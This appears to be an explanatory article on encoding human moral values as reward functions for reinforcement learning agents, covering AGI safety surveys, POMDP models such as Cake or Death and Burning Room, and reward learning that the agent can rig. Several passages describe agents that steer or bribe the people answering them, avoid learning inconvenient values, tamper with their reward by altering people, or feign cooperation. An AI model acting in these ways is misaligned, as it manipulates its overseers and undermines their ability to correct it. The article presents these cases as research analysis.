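# Human moral values as reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

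## How AGI safety surveys turn ethics into a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent receives a number, the reward, for each action, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play chess and Go, and later to tune the answers of chatbots. AI safety researchers have also applied it to ethics, reasoning that if a reward function can express the aim of winning a game, another might express honesty, fairness or concern for the injured. A moral reward is such a function, or the part of a larger one that represents moral values rather than success at a task.

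The idea of treating moral values as a reward appears regularly in surveys of the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Usually, the agent learns the reward from people and then acts to maximise it. Some survey writers reject a step that others take for granted.

### A moral decision in numbers

Consider a drone that carries a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. The straight route crosses a nature reserve and would scatter a herd of antelope; the way round takes longer. At any moment the positions of the drone and the herd make up the state, and the headings open to the drone are the actions. The reward function gives a number to each state and action. Here it might give −10 for every minute in the air, +100 on arrival, and a penalty of some size, c, for flying over the herd. A policy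 is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts compared with the same reward now. Suppose γ is 0.9, the straight route takes two minutes and the detour takes four. The straight route gives a reward of −(10 + c) in the first minute and 90 in the second, for a return of 71 − c. The detour gives −10 in each of the first three minutes and 90 in the fourth, for a return of about 38.5. The returns are equal when c is about 32.5. The best policy therefore scatters the herd if the programmer sets the penalty c at 10 but takes the detour if it is 50, and no theorem of reinforcement learning determines which penalty is right.

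Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A standard reward function also ignores this history, so a promise that the operator made to the park rangers last week affects the drone's reward only if the state includes it.

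The agent usually starts without the probabilities or the rewards and has to find a good policy by trying things. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network produces the estimates. The procedure is the same whether the rewards represent points in a game or frightened animals.

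In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) examined how people choose reward values. Programmers mostly set them by hand and adjust them until the agent behaves as intended. In published reward functions for self-driving cars, the penalty for a collision ranges from 10 to 1,000. In one experiment they cite, experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward for a four-by-four grid. Rigley and colleagues propose taking the values from mathematical models that specialists already use. They trained simulated drones to bring disaster aid, cross a game reserve and deliver a defibrillator. Across 90 experiments, the model-based rewards gave better and more consistent results than the hand-set ones. The model-based rewards still involve moral choices. The disaster reward, for example, multiplies the predicted deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of the damage, which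 assumes that all three matter equally.

### Where three surveys put ethics

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) classifies such choices as part of value specification, the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. It distinguishes this from reliability, which is whether the system keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it, and corrigibility, which is whether it cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design. Value specification is a problem because, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Making the drone more intelligent would help it cross the reserve more efficiently but would not add a penalty for scattering the herd.

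*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an older survey first released in 2013, already contains most of the argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide designs for a safe AGI into top-down ones, which start from a stated ethical theory, and bottom-up ones, which let moral behaviour develop through evolution or training. They class value learning as top-down and reinforcement learning as bottom-up, and reach opposite verdicts on them.

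In value learning, as Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, a machine observes what people do, infers their preferences as a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, much as a reward function scores states and actions), and then tries to satisfy everyone's preferences. Daniel Dewey's version starts from a probability distribution over the utility functions that people might have and looks for the best match. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise several difficulties. Human desires change over time. They also violate the axioms that a coherent utility function requires, and treating the violations as random noise around a "true" function seems to misdescribe people, because their choices come from several competing systems in the brain. People also have desires about their own desires, so an addict may want a drug and also want not to want it.

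One response is to aim at what people would want on reflection. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a machine might have to model the values of everyone on Earth and how those values would develop. They add that it would need to behave safely long before it had finished. There may also be several valid ways to extrapolate and no objective way to choose among them. Sotala and Yampolskiy still conclude that value learning would be the most reliable approach to a freely acting AGI, if anyone could make it work.

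The earliest of these surveys is much more critical of reinforcement learning, which it calls unworkable as a route to a safe AGI. In this approach, a trainer rewards the machine for ethical choices and leaves it to work out the underlying rules. The survey argues that the machine's goal is always to maximise its total reward by any means, so it stays safe only as long as people can stop it from collecting reward in ways they dislike. It reports that Bill Hibbard withdrew his proposal to train AGIs on human happiness because such a machine could maximise its reward by altering people to be happy against their will. The survey therefore only partly turns ethics into a reinforcement learning problem. It keeps the plan to learn from people a function for the machine to maximise, but rejects an external reward delivered through a channel that a capable machine could seize.

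By 2018 the separation between value learning and reinforcement learning had mostly gone. Everitt and colleagues call reinforcement learning the most promising framework for building AGI and treat value learning as a set of ways to learn the reward function. An agent can learn it from an expert's actions (inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL), from people's comparisons of short clips of its behaviour, or from stories. They also show that the older worry remains, since an agent that learns its reward while it acts may have an incentive to influence the data it learns from.

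The survey gives morality two short paragraphs in its section on value specification. It notes that researchers disagree about which moral theory is right and says machine learning "may partially sidestep the need to commit" to one, but it concedes that the choice of data and learning algorithm may influence which theory the machine ends up with. A team that decides whose behaviour to record has made a moral choice, even if nobody on the team has named a theory. Not all the proposals the survey lists fit the reward formulation. David Abel and colleagues would use a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state, as a framework for machine ethics. Kyle Bogosian would build an AGI that stays uncertain about which moral theory is correct, and another writer would base moral AI on Stoic virtues instead of reward maximisation.

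Ji, Qiu and colleagues' survey *AI Alignment* (2023, since revised) makes "ethicality" one of four objectives of alignment, alongside robustness, interpretability and controllability. It covers formal frameworks for machine ethics under assurance, the part about checking systems, rather than under training methods, where readers of earlier surveys would expect them. The survey lists three families of framework. Logical systems express duties and permissions as formulas, which sometimes make it possible to prove that an agent will respect them. MDP-based methods include ethics shaping, in which designers add rewards for ethical conduct and penalties for unethical conduct to the task reward, as well as designs that keep ethical decisions out of the reward function altogether. The third family uses game theory and voting theory for cases with many agents or many people.

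A page later Ji and colleagues write that "we cannot simply define complex human values as reward functions", and give as the reason Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. They seem to be objecting to hand-written moral rewards rather than to the whole formulation, since the survey's chapters on training deal at length with reward models, which are learned functions that predict how people would rate a piece of behaviour, and with the reinforcement learning that uses them. They see problems with learned rewards too, and mention that a single reward model may struggle to capture the values of a diverse society.

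### What researchers change when they build such agents

Surveys of proposals contain little information about practice. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically reviewed papers that appeared before 4 January 2024. Their search of seven databases returned 605 results. They report keeping 62 papers in the introduction but 48 in their account of the selection, so the actual number is unclear.

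Vishwanath and colleagues sorted papers by the component of the learning system that researchers changed to get ethical behaviour. They list 22 papers under the reward function and 8 under the policy, with 3 in both groups. Far fewer changed the value function (the estimates of future return), the neural network's objective or something else. The reward function is therefore the most common place to put ethics, but its share is 35% if the total is 62 papers and 46% if it is 48. The total also affects their claim that a majority of papers changed either the reward or the policy, because the 27 papers that did so are a majority of 48 but not of 62.

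Some teams add an ethical reward to the task reward and train the agent on both, while others treat ethics as a constraint that the agent must not break. Still others work with several agents and equate ethical behaviour with what benefits the agents as a group, typically in games about sharing food or water. The test cases are small. In one, a Pac-Man agent has to learn that eating ghosts is wrong. In another, agents must carry rubbish to a bin even though throwing it at each other would be quicker. Vishwanath and colleagues doubt that some of the examples concern ethics, and cite a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes.

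Most of the papers commit to no moral theory, but the review sorts them into consequentialist (12 entries, one of them a duplicate), deontological (12), virtue-ethical (4) and those that rely on the values of human experts (13). These counts are less informative than they seem, because the reviewers classed a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms. They could identify whose ethics the agent was meant to follow in only 14 papers, most often the designer's. When researchers have agents learn from data in the hope of avoiding the choice of a moral theory, readers often cannot tell what was supposed to count as good behaviour for the agent.

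### Surveys and reviews of 2025 and 2026

More recent reviewers still find this formulation in most of the work they read, but they are less willing to adopt it themselves. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow. Some researchers still define it as the coordination of objective functions. McKinlay and colleagues trace that view to a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a machine act together while the machine learns the human's reward. They define alignment without reference to an objective function, as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that has to express abstract values in different contexts and balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

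In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) return to the division between top-down and bottom-up approaches and choose top-down. They accept that learning from human behaviour avoids the need to fix ethical rules in advance, but argue that the training data may be biased and the result may lack moral robustness, whereas stated principles can be inspected. Their survey therefore sorts principles into universal ones, those of nations and industries, and those of single organisations, and treats reinforcement learning as one technical means of implementing them. In their account, the learning system no longer has to find out what the values are, as it did in 2018.

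Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, oppose this formulation and provide the best data on how common it is. Pairs of annotators read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and answered the same questions about each. The table gives the main results and how often the annotators agreed on each question.

| What the papers do | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators |
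|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Do not define values | 79% | 75% |
| Do not say which group's values count | 91% | 80% |
| Treat values as static | 53% | 51% |

The figures on utility and preferences are fairly reliable, but the figure on static values is nearly worthless because annotators agreed about it only half the time. The sample is also biased towards the result. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite four influential works, most of them about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's ratings and then train a language model to score highly on it. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into that method. The 87% figure therefore describes one very large family of research and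 is little evidence about machine ethics in the logical tradition.

Two other works from 2026 reconsider this formulation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a recent trend in which researchers treat moral good and evil as "nothing but further user-specified goals", to be expressed in a separate reward function or added to a larger one. They consider this approach sensible but very general, and object that it often gives no clear criterion for when an agent's behaviour counts as moral. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) examines when misalignment arises rather than which values to encode. It draws on the economics of principals and agents, such as employers and employees, to argue that misalignment arises when the machine's objectives are mis-specified or when one side has information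 that the other lacks. This account keeps the objective function but adds the relationship between principal and agent.

None of the three counts covers the newest research. Vishwanath and colleagues stopped at the start of 2024, McKinlay and colleagues at November 2023, and Smart and colleagues at 2024. Knoks and Slavkovik judge that the trend continues, but there is no count for the period since then.

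### The assumption behind the formulation

The proposals to learn a moral reward assume that a rational agent will learn human moral preferences from social interaction, though none of the surveys states this assumption in full. Smart and colleagues come closest when they describe the field's premise that an AI can learn people's values and utility functions by observing their behaviour. Everitt and colleagues add that people must choose at least somewhat rationally for their actions to reveal their preferences. Ji and colleagues give the clearest example of the social setting, a project that placed AI in a simulated human society to learn values by mimicking social interactions. The assumption combines claims about the machine, the people it observes and social life, and each can be false while the others are true.

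The machine is said to learn and act rationally, but "rational" has a narrow meaning here. Knoks and Slavkovik define it as maximal efficiency in achieving explicitly specified goals, so a rational agent with a bad reward function will pursue bad goals efficiently. Sotala and Yampolskiy report proposals that respect for the freedom and well-being of others follows logically for any rational agent, or that competition will favour machines that cooperate. They answer that the best evolutionary strategy is to *appear* cooperative and act selfishly when one can get away with it, and that an AGI far stronger than people might gain nothing from treating them well. If they are right, moral content has to come from the reward.

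Even then the machine may learn something its trainers did not intend. A drone that has flown around every herd in training may have learned to avoid brown patches on the ground instead, and the difference will show only when it meets a herd on snow. Ji and colleagues describe a real case from the video game CoinRun, where an agent trained to fetch a coin often ran to the end of the level instead after testers moved the coin. The agent still played skillfully but pursued the wrong goal.

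The people the machine observes must also be rational enough to reveal what they value. Suppose the drone learns from human pilots who want to spare the antelope but regularly misjudge how long the detour takes. A learner that assumes their choices reflect their values will conclude that they care little about animals. The addict in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is a harder case, because the gap between what he does and what he would wish to want doesn't come from a miscalculation. Everitt and colleagues suggest that asking people for their preferences helps, because stating a preference correctly may be easier than acting on it.

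The claim that social life carries moral information is open to doubt. If pilots who never made mistakes were paid by the delivery, and so flew straight over the herd, a perfect learner would recover their preferences exactly but would have learned what pays, not what is right. The robot chef in the review by Vishwanath and colleagues is a smaller example of the same problem, because a taste for salt is a preference with no moral standing. People also do not always behave better when the stakes are higher. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological findings that people who feel powerful devalue those with less power and tend to ignore social norms, and an AGI might well be in a position of power when it applied what it had learned.

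The surveys give this claim less attention than the other two. Everitt and colleagues discuss human irrationality at some length and cite attempts to model it, but they say little about which behaviour should count as moral evidence, beyond remarking that the data may influence the resulting theory. A learner would infer different moral rewards from records of pilots who go round the reserve than from records of pilots who cross it, and it could not determine from the records alone which pilots to follow.

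## Treating the right moral reward as a hidden fact

A drone could ask its operator how much the antelope count if its records do not settle the question. Suppose the penalty c for scattering the herd is either 10 or 50, the operator knows which, and the drone considers the two equally likely. On the earlier figures, the straight route returns 61 if c is 10 and 21 if c is 50, an average of 41. The detour returns about 38.5 in both cases, so a drone that goes by the averages flies over the herd. A drone that could ask without losing time would fly straight if c were 10 and take the detour if c were 50, for an average of about 49.8. If it had to hover for a minute while it waited for the answer, the average would drop to about 34.8, and it would do better to fly straight without asking.

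In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) turned this kind of reasoning into a general proposal. They treat the right moral reward as a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe, and they treat asking a person as an action whose value the agent can calculate.

### The utility function in the hidden state

Their model is a POMDP, which adds two parts to an ordinary MDP: a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function O(ω | s′, a), the probability that the agent observes ω when action a has led to the hidden state s′. Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

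b′(s′) ∝ O(ω | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. The sum runs over all the states s the agent might have been in, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to one. A policy now maps the whole history of observations to an action. Its value is Σ b(s)V(s), the return it would earn from each possible starting state, weighted by that state's probability. The best policy therefore considers the information an action reveals as well as its immediate reward.

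Engineers usually put physical unknowns in the hidden state, such as which of two identical corridors a robot is standing in. Abel and colleagues add a single "true" ethical utility function to it. A person's answer is an observation that is more likely under some utility functions than others, so hearing it shifts the agent's belief towards the functions that make it more likely, while the objective stays the same.

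Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses "moral fact" for any fact that programmers have made relevant to the agent's morality, such as what the operator would say about antelope. We can therefore call the right reward a fact without assuming that there is objective moral truth.

### Cake or Death

Armstrong's paper also supplied the standard test case, which he based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and considers each equally likely. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer. In the POMDP that Abel and colleagues built, baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else earns 0. Baking and killing end the problem, while asking reveals the hidden state without changing it.

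| Policy | Return if baking is ethical | Return if killing is ethical | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what the answer says | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The companion always says "cake" if baking is ethical and never does if killing is, so one answer moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to certainty. Asking is the best policy, and Abel and colleagues call it the sensible one.

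Decision theorists measure the value of a question in the same way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write V(b) for the expected utility of the best action under the present belief. The value of a question is the average of V over the beliefs that the possible answers would produce, minus V(b). The agent should ask only if this exceeds the utility lost by asking. In Cake or Death the value is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. It shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent starts out 90% sure that killing is ethical, the expected utility is 2.8 for asking and 2.7 for killing at once. If asking also reduced utility by 0.2, the agent would kill three people without asking. Discounting makes asking less worthwhile too, because asking uses up a turn. In the original example, the expected utility of asking becomes 2γ, which is less than the 1.5 from killing at once when γ is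 below 0.75.

The agent that asks will still kill if the companion says "death". Knoks and Slavkovik object that the model therefore implies that killing three people is morally right in that state. They give a parallel case about self-interest, in which an agent unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or commit suicide asks first and then does whichever it is told is rational. They allow that Abel and colleagues may have meant the death state as a mere possibility or as a joke, and they grant that the model's reward function at least gives the word "moral" something to refer to. But in their view the behaviour is moral only by accident, since Abel and colleagues consider the policy "sensible" because it maximises expected reward.

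The objection is sound as far as it goes, though a defender could reply that no one would seriously give killing an even chance. But then the moral judgment is made by whoever chooses the starting probabilities and rewards, because the agent has no other grounds for rejecting an answer. The choice of rewards is also odd. A wrongful killing of three people scores 0, the same as an unwanted cake, although any penalty above 2 would rank baking at once above killing at once. Comparing one cake with three deaths also assumes that the two moralities share a scale, which is a problem for any mixture of moral theories.

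### An agent that prefers not to know

Armstrong had built his agent differently. It gives every candidate utility function u a probability of being correct, written P(C(u)), and maximises the mixture. Given its past evidence e, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | e, a) Σ u(w) P(C(u) | w)

where the first sum is over possible worlds w and the second over the candidate functions. A world here is a complete history, including any question the agent asked and the answer it got. The weights in the mixture change as answers come in, so the agent is always pursuing a target that its own actions can move.

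A small slip in the formula is enough to cause trouble. If programmers let the probability of correctness depend only on the evidence and the action, P(C(u) | e, a), the agent judges its future deeds by its present, undecided values. It foresees that after asking it will bake one cake or kill three people, with equal probability, and it values each cake and each death at one half. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, while killing without asking is worth 1.5. It doesn't ask. With the correct formula asking is worth 2, as Armstrong had already worked out in an earlier blog post, *Cake, or death!*

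The correct formula still fails in a subtler case. Suppose the agent has worked out that its companion would say "cake" if asked. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, its values remain evenly split because nobody has given an answer, so it kills three people and scores 1.5. The agent avoids asking because it knows what the answer would be, and if cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been just as eager for someone to confirm that cake is right.

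Abel and colleagues remove this incentive by making the utility function part of the environment that produces the answers. In their POMDP, the agent can be sure of hearing "cake" only if it is already sure that baking is ethical. Killing is then worth 0, and baking is worth 1 whether or not the agent asks first, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. A reader of *Cake, or death!* had made nearly the same point in the comments, writing that the puzzle seems to go away if a "world" includes what the programmer would say under each strategy, whether or not the agent asks.

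Armstrong's own remedy was a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics". No action should change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct, although it may change the actual probability a great deal. He then showed that this condition is too weak. In his example, the agent can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard one, and it will learn whether cake or death is the easy option before it acts. If cake and death are equally likely to be moral, it expects a utility of 1.5, since it will make three of whichever is easy. If a reliable source tells it that the moral option is the hard one, it expects only 1, so it would rather not hear this, even though the news doesn't make either cake or death more likely to be moral. The condition therefore also has to hold given any further fact. Armstrong admitted that he did not know how to build such an agent,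 or whether so strong a condition would be useful. A Bayesian agent with a fixed hidden utility avoids the problem more simply, because if it expects a reliable source to tell it something, it already believes it.

The other design in Armstrong's paper drops the probabilities and makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function switches from u to v, the agent receives a correction equal to the utility it would have expected under u minus the utility it expects under v. Its expected total is then the same whether or not the switch happens, so it has no incentive to block or encourage the switch. Abel and colleagues point out that it also has no incentive to learn what is ethical, and Armstrong concedes that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

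Armstrong also described how a capable agent could steer the answers it gets. It might ask leading questions, choose a moment when people are tired, or pick whichever version of a dilemma draws the reply it wants. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and answer itself. If a POMDP's observation function distinguishes bribed answers from honest ones, a bribed answer carries no information and is worth nothing to the agent. The observation function for Cake or Death makes every answer match the hidden state, so an agent using it would take any answer as true, even a bribed one.

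### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues also devised a second dilemma. An object lies in a room that may be on fire, and its owner sends a robot to fetch it. The short route leads through the fire, which has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long route avoids the fire, but the object has a 5% chance of burning before the robot reaches it. The robot does not know whether the owner cares more about the object or about the robot. The short route might be worth the risk to the robot for a beloved pet, but not for a can of soda.

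The robot earns 10 for bringing the object out by the short route and 6 by the long one. It loses 10 if the object burns and 0.5 for asking which matters more to the owner, the robot or the object. If the fire destroys the robot, the loss is 20 when the robot matters more and 5 when the object does. Without a fire, the short route is worth 10 and the robot has no reason to ask. With a fire, Abel and colleagues give the long route a value of 5.7 in either case, and the short route −11 if the robot matters more and 6.5 if the object does. They conclude that the robot should ask, and then take the short route only if the object matters more.

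This conclusion does not follow from their figures alone. Let q be the probability that the object matters more. With no discounting, asking first is worth

−0.5 + 6.5q + 5.7(1 − q) = 5.2 + 0.8q

and this exceeds 5.7 only if q is greater than 0.625. Abel and colleagues state no starting belief for this problem. At even odds, which they used in Cake or Death, asking is worth 5.6 and loses to the long route. Discounting makes matters worse, since with γ at 0.95 asking never beats the long route, whatever the robot believes.

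Some of the figures are also wrong by the paper's own reward function. The long route's value of 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty of 10 for an object that burns. Including that penalty at the 5% risk lowers the route's value to 5.2 and the threshold for asking to about 0.38. The two values for the short route follow different rules. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, where the robot delivers the object only if it survives, but the 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, where the object arrives even when the robot burns. The table applies one change at a time to the printed values.

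| Scoring | Long route | Short route, robot matters more | Short route, object matters more | Asking first, even odds | Asking is best if q is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 5.7 | −11 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.625 and 0.97 |
| Penalty charged for a burned object on the long route | 5.2 | −11 | 6.5 | 5.35 | 0.38 and 0.97 |
| Object always arrives by the short route | 5.7 | −4 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.625 and 0.95 |
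| Object arrives only if the robot survives | 5.7 | −11 | −0.5 | 5.2 | never |

Above the upper limit, the robot is confident enough to walk into the fire without asking. In the last row, the long route is better whatever the owner prefers, so asking just loses half a point. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the related principle that a question has no positive information value if the answer would change neither the agent's beliefs and permissions nor the value of its later actions. Burning Room extends this to an answer that does change the robot's belief but is still worthless, because the robot would act the same way after either reply.

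Whether the robot consults its owner thus depends on half a point in the value of one route. It also depends on how much the designer values punctuality, which has little to do with ethics. If the reward for a late delivery were 7 instead of 6, the long route would be worth 6.65, more than the short route ever is, and the robot would never ask. The owner's preference also affects only one part of the reward, the value placed on the robot, so burning a pet loses the same 10 points as burning a can of soda. The experiment was meant to demonstrate that solving the POMDP leads to sensible behaviour, but it shows that this depends on choosing sensible numbers. An advantage of the method is that the numbers are written down, so anyone can recompute them and find mistakes.

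The same dependence weakens a safety argument that Abel and colleagues draw from the example. They argue that an agent that considers the penalties for gathering information would not carry out horrible medical experiments on people to discover whether such experiments are unethical. This is true if the expected penalty is high, but the agent weights a moral penalty by the probability it assigns to that penalty being real. If it assigns a 1% chance to a moral penalty of 20, the expected penalty for the experiment is 0.2, which is less than the robot's penalty for asking its owner a question.

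### Who writes the list, and what an answer means

Abel and colleagues prefer their approach to rule-based systems because those systems cannot reason about conditions missing from their knowledge base. MedEthEx, for instance, a program that advises on medical dilemmas, can learn from examples which duty outweighs which, but its designers had to supply the duties. The POMDP has a similar limitation because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so an agent can only come to believe in a utility function that was on its list from the start. The agent in Cake or Death could not learn that it should leave people alone, however often its companion told it to. Abel and colleagues accept that someone has to model the space of utilities and the observation function, and suggest that methods such as inverse reinforcement learning could help.

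Language models can write the list during the conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, note that nobody can list everything a user might want, and that the prior and the model of how users answer may both be unreliable. In their question-answering tests, a language model proposes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to decide whether to ask or act. In simulated household tasks, the same method satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. However, the users were also simulated, and their preferences were minor ones, such as for non-dairy milk. For moral questions, the language model's guesses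 would determine which moralities were considered at all, so whoever trained the model would in effect have written the list.

The agent also needs a model of what people's answers mean. In assistance games, a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot see. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that how the machine updates its belief after a human action depends on the whole policy it assumes the person is following. For example, a shrug means consent if the person always objects to bad plans, but it is uninformative if they never object.

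In Cake or Death, the companion is always right. Suppose instead that the companion is right with probability r. After hearing "cake", the agent expects a reward of r from baking and 3(1 − r) from killing, so it bakes only if r is above 0.75. If r is 0.7, the agent will kill three people whatever the answer, so it has no reason to ask. With a penalty of 100 for wrongful killing, however, it would kill after hearing "death" only if r were above about 0.97. It is just as dangerous for the agent to trust its companion too much. If it wrongly believes the companion infallible, a single lie or joke makes it certain of the wrong answer. If a second companion it also believes infallible contradicts the first, the model assigns that event a probability of zero and Bayes' rule gives no result.

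Conflicting answers raise the harder question of whether there is a hidden fact to find. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever the parent says. Banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the parents always agree, the child learns something about the world by asking either one. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own values by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent can push the expected result in a direction it likes, and "uninfluenceable" if the reward depends only on the environment and the agent just finds out what it is.

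They tested this on a small grid where the money was worth 10, the stethoscope was worth 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knew it. The agent gave each career half weight as long as it asked nobody, so it went straight for the money and calculated its reward as 4.9. Its reward was −0.1 under the function it was supposed to learn, while an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In another version, the parents' answers were independent, and the agent asked the father because he stood closer. It averaged 2.45 when scored by the mother's opinion, compared with 5.0 for an agent that walked over to her.

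The mother's opinion was correct only because the experimenters had said so. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the right reward as whatever the agent would have been told if it had followed a fixed default policy, which in this case meant going to the mother. The agent cannot influence a reward defined this way, but someone must decide in advance whose opinion determines it. Armstrong and colleagues add that someone would also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely, and that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They also model their misbehaving agent in a POMDP, so using a POMDP does not in itself prevent the misbehaviour. Abel and colleagues' agent avoids it because they assume that there is one true utility function and that every answer reflects it. They list conflicts between teachers as an open problem, and suggest either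 making one person responsible for teaching the agent or having it maximise some combination of people's preferences.

### Calculating the best policy

Even with a good list and honest answers, the agent has to solve the POMDP. Cake or Death can be solved in a few lines because it has only three relevant policies, but the number of possible histories generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) collects results on how hard POMDPs are to solve. The problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no fast method is known. It is undecidable over an infinite horizon, so no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. These are worst-case results, and problems with a helpful structure can be much easier. Abel and colleagues hoped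 for approximate methods that would guarantee an agent never strays too far from the best ethical behaviour.

Approximate methods have since improved a lot, mostly without such guarantees. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help build houses in the video game Minecraft when only the human player knows the design. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. One neural network predicts the human's actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses the predictions to plan. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from about 200 to 158 and built about 27% of the house itself. It also saved real players work. So having many candidates is no longer a barrier in itself. But the researchers could draw the designs from an existing collection of houses, score each block as right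 or wrong, and fit their model of the player to recordings of people building. Nobody has a comparable collection of moralities with a scoring rule for each.

An agent can reduce computation by looking only one question ahead. Dong and colleagues had language models do this in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, the agent reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence-based rule. The experimenters had fixed the stakes at 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease. An agent that looks one question ahead can miss a pair of questions that would be decisive together if neither is useful alone, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own one-step method myopic for this reason.

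Their experiments also bear on whether a rational agent would ask about human preferences unprompted. When the simulated user could correct a bad answer afterwards, their method asked less and relied on the corrections. That is rational if mistakes are easy to undo, but in Cake or Death they are not. Ordinary reasoning models, without the explicit calculation, asked fewer questions the more effort they put into reasoning. They seemed to use that effort to compose a better answer to the request as they had first understood it.

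## Inferring moral preferences from what people choose

An agent that asks people what they value has to interrupt them and then interpret their answers. People also give evidence about their values whenever they make a choice. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from those choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate IRL to revealed preference in economics. They point out that an engineer who only wants a robot to copy a skilled driver need not care whether the inferred reward matches the driver's real motives. The match does matter if the goal is for a machine to learn what the driver values.

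### From choices back to a reward

An IRL algorithm takes a policy, or a record of choices, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The learner usually knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. It also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's choices depend on their reward. The simplest model is that people always take the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward. Many researchers therefore use a noisy version called Boltzmann rationality:

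P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the return that Q-learning estimates, and the sum runs over all available actions. If a choice has no later consequences, Q equals the reward R, and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βR). The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches one.

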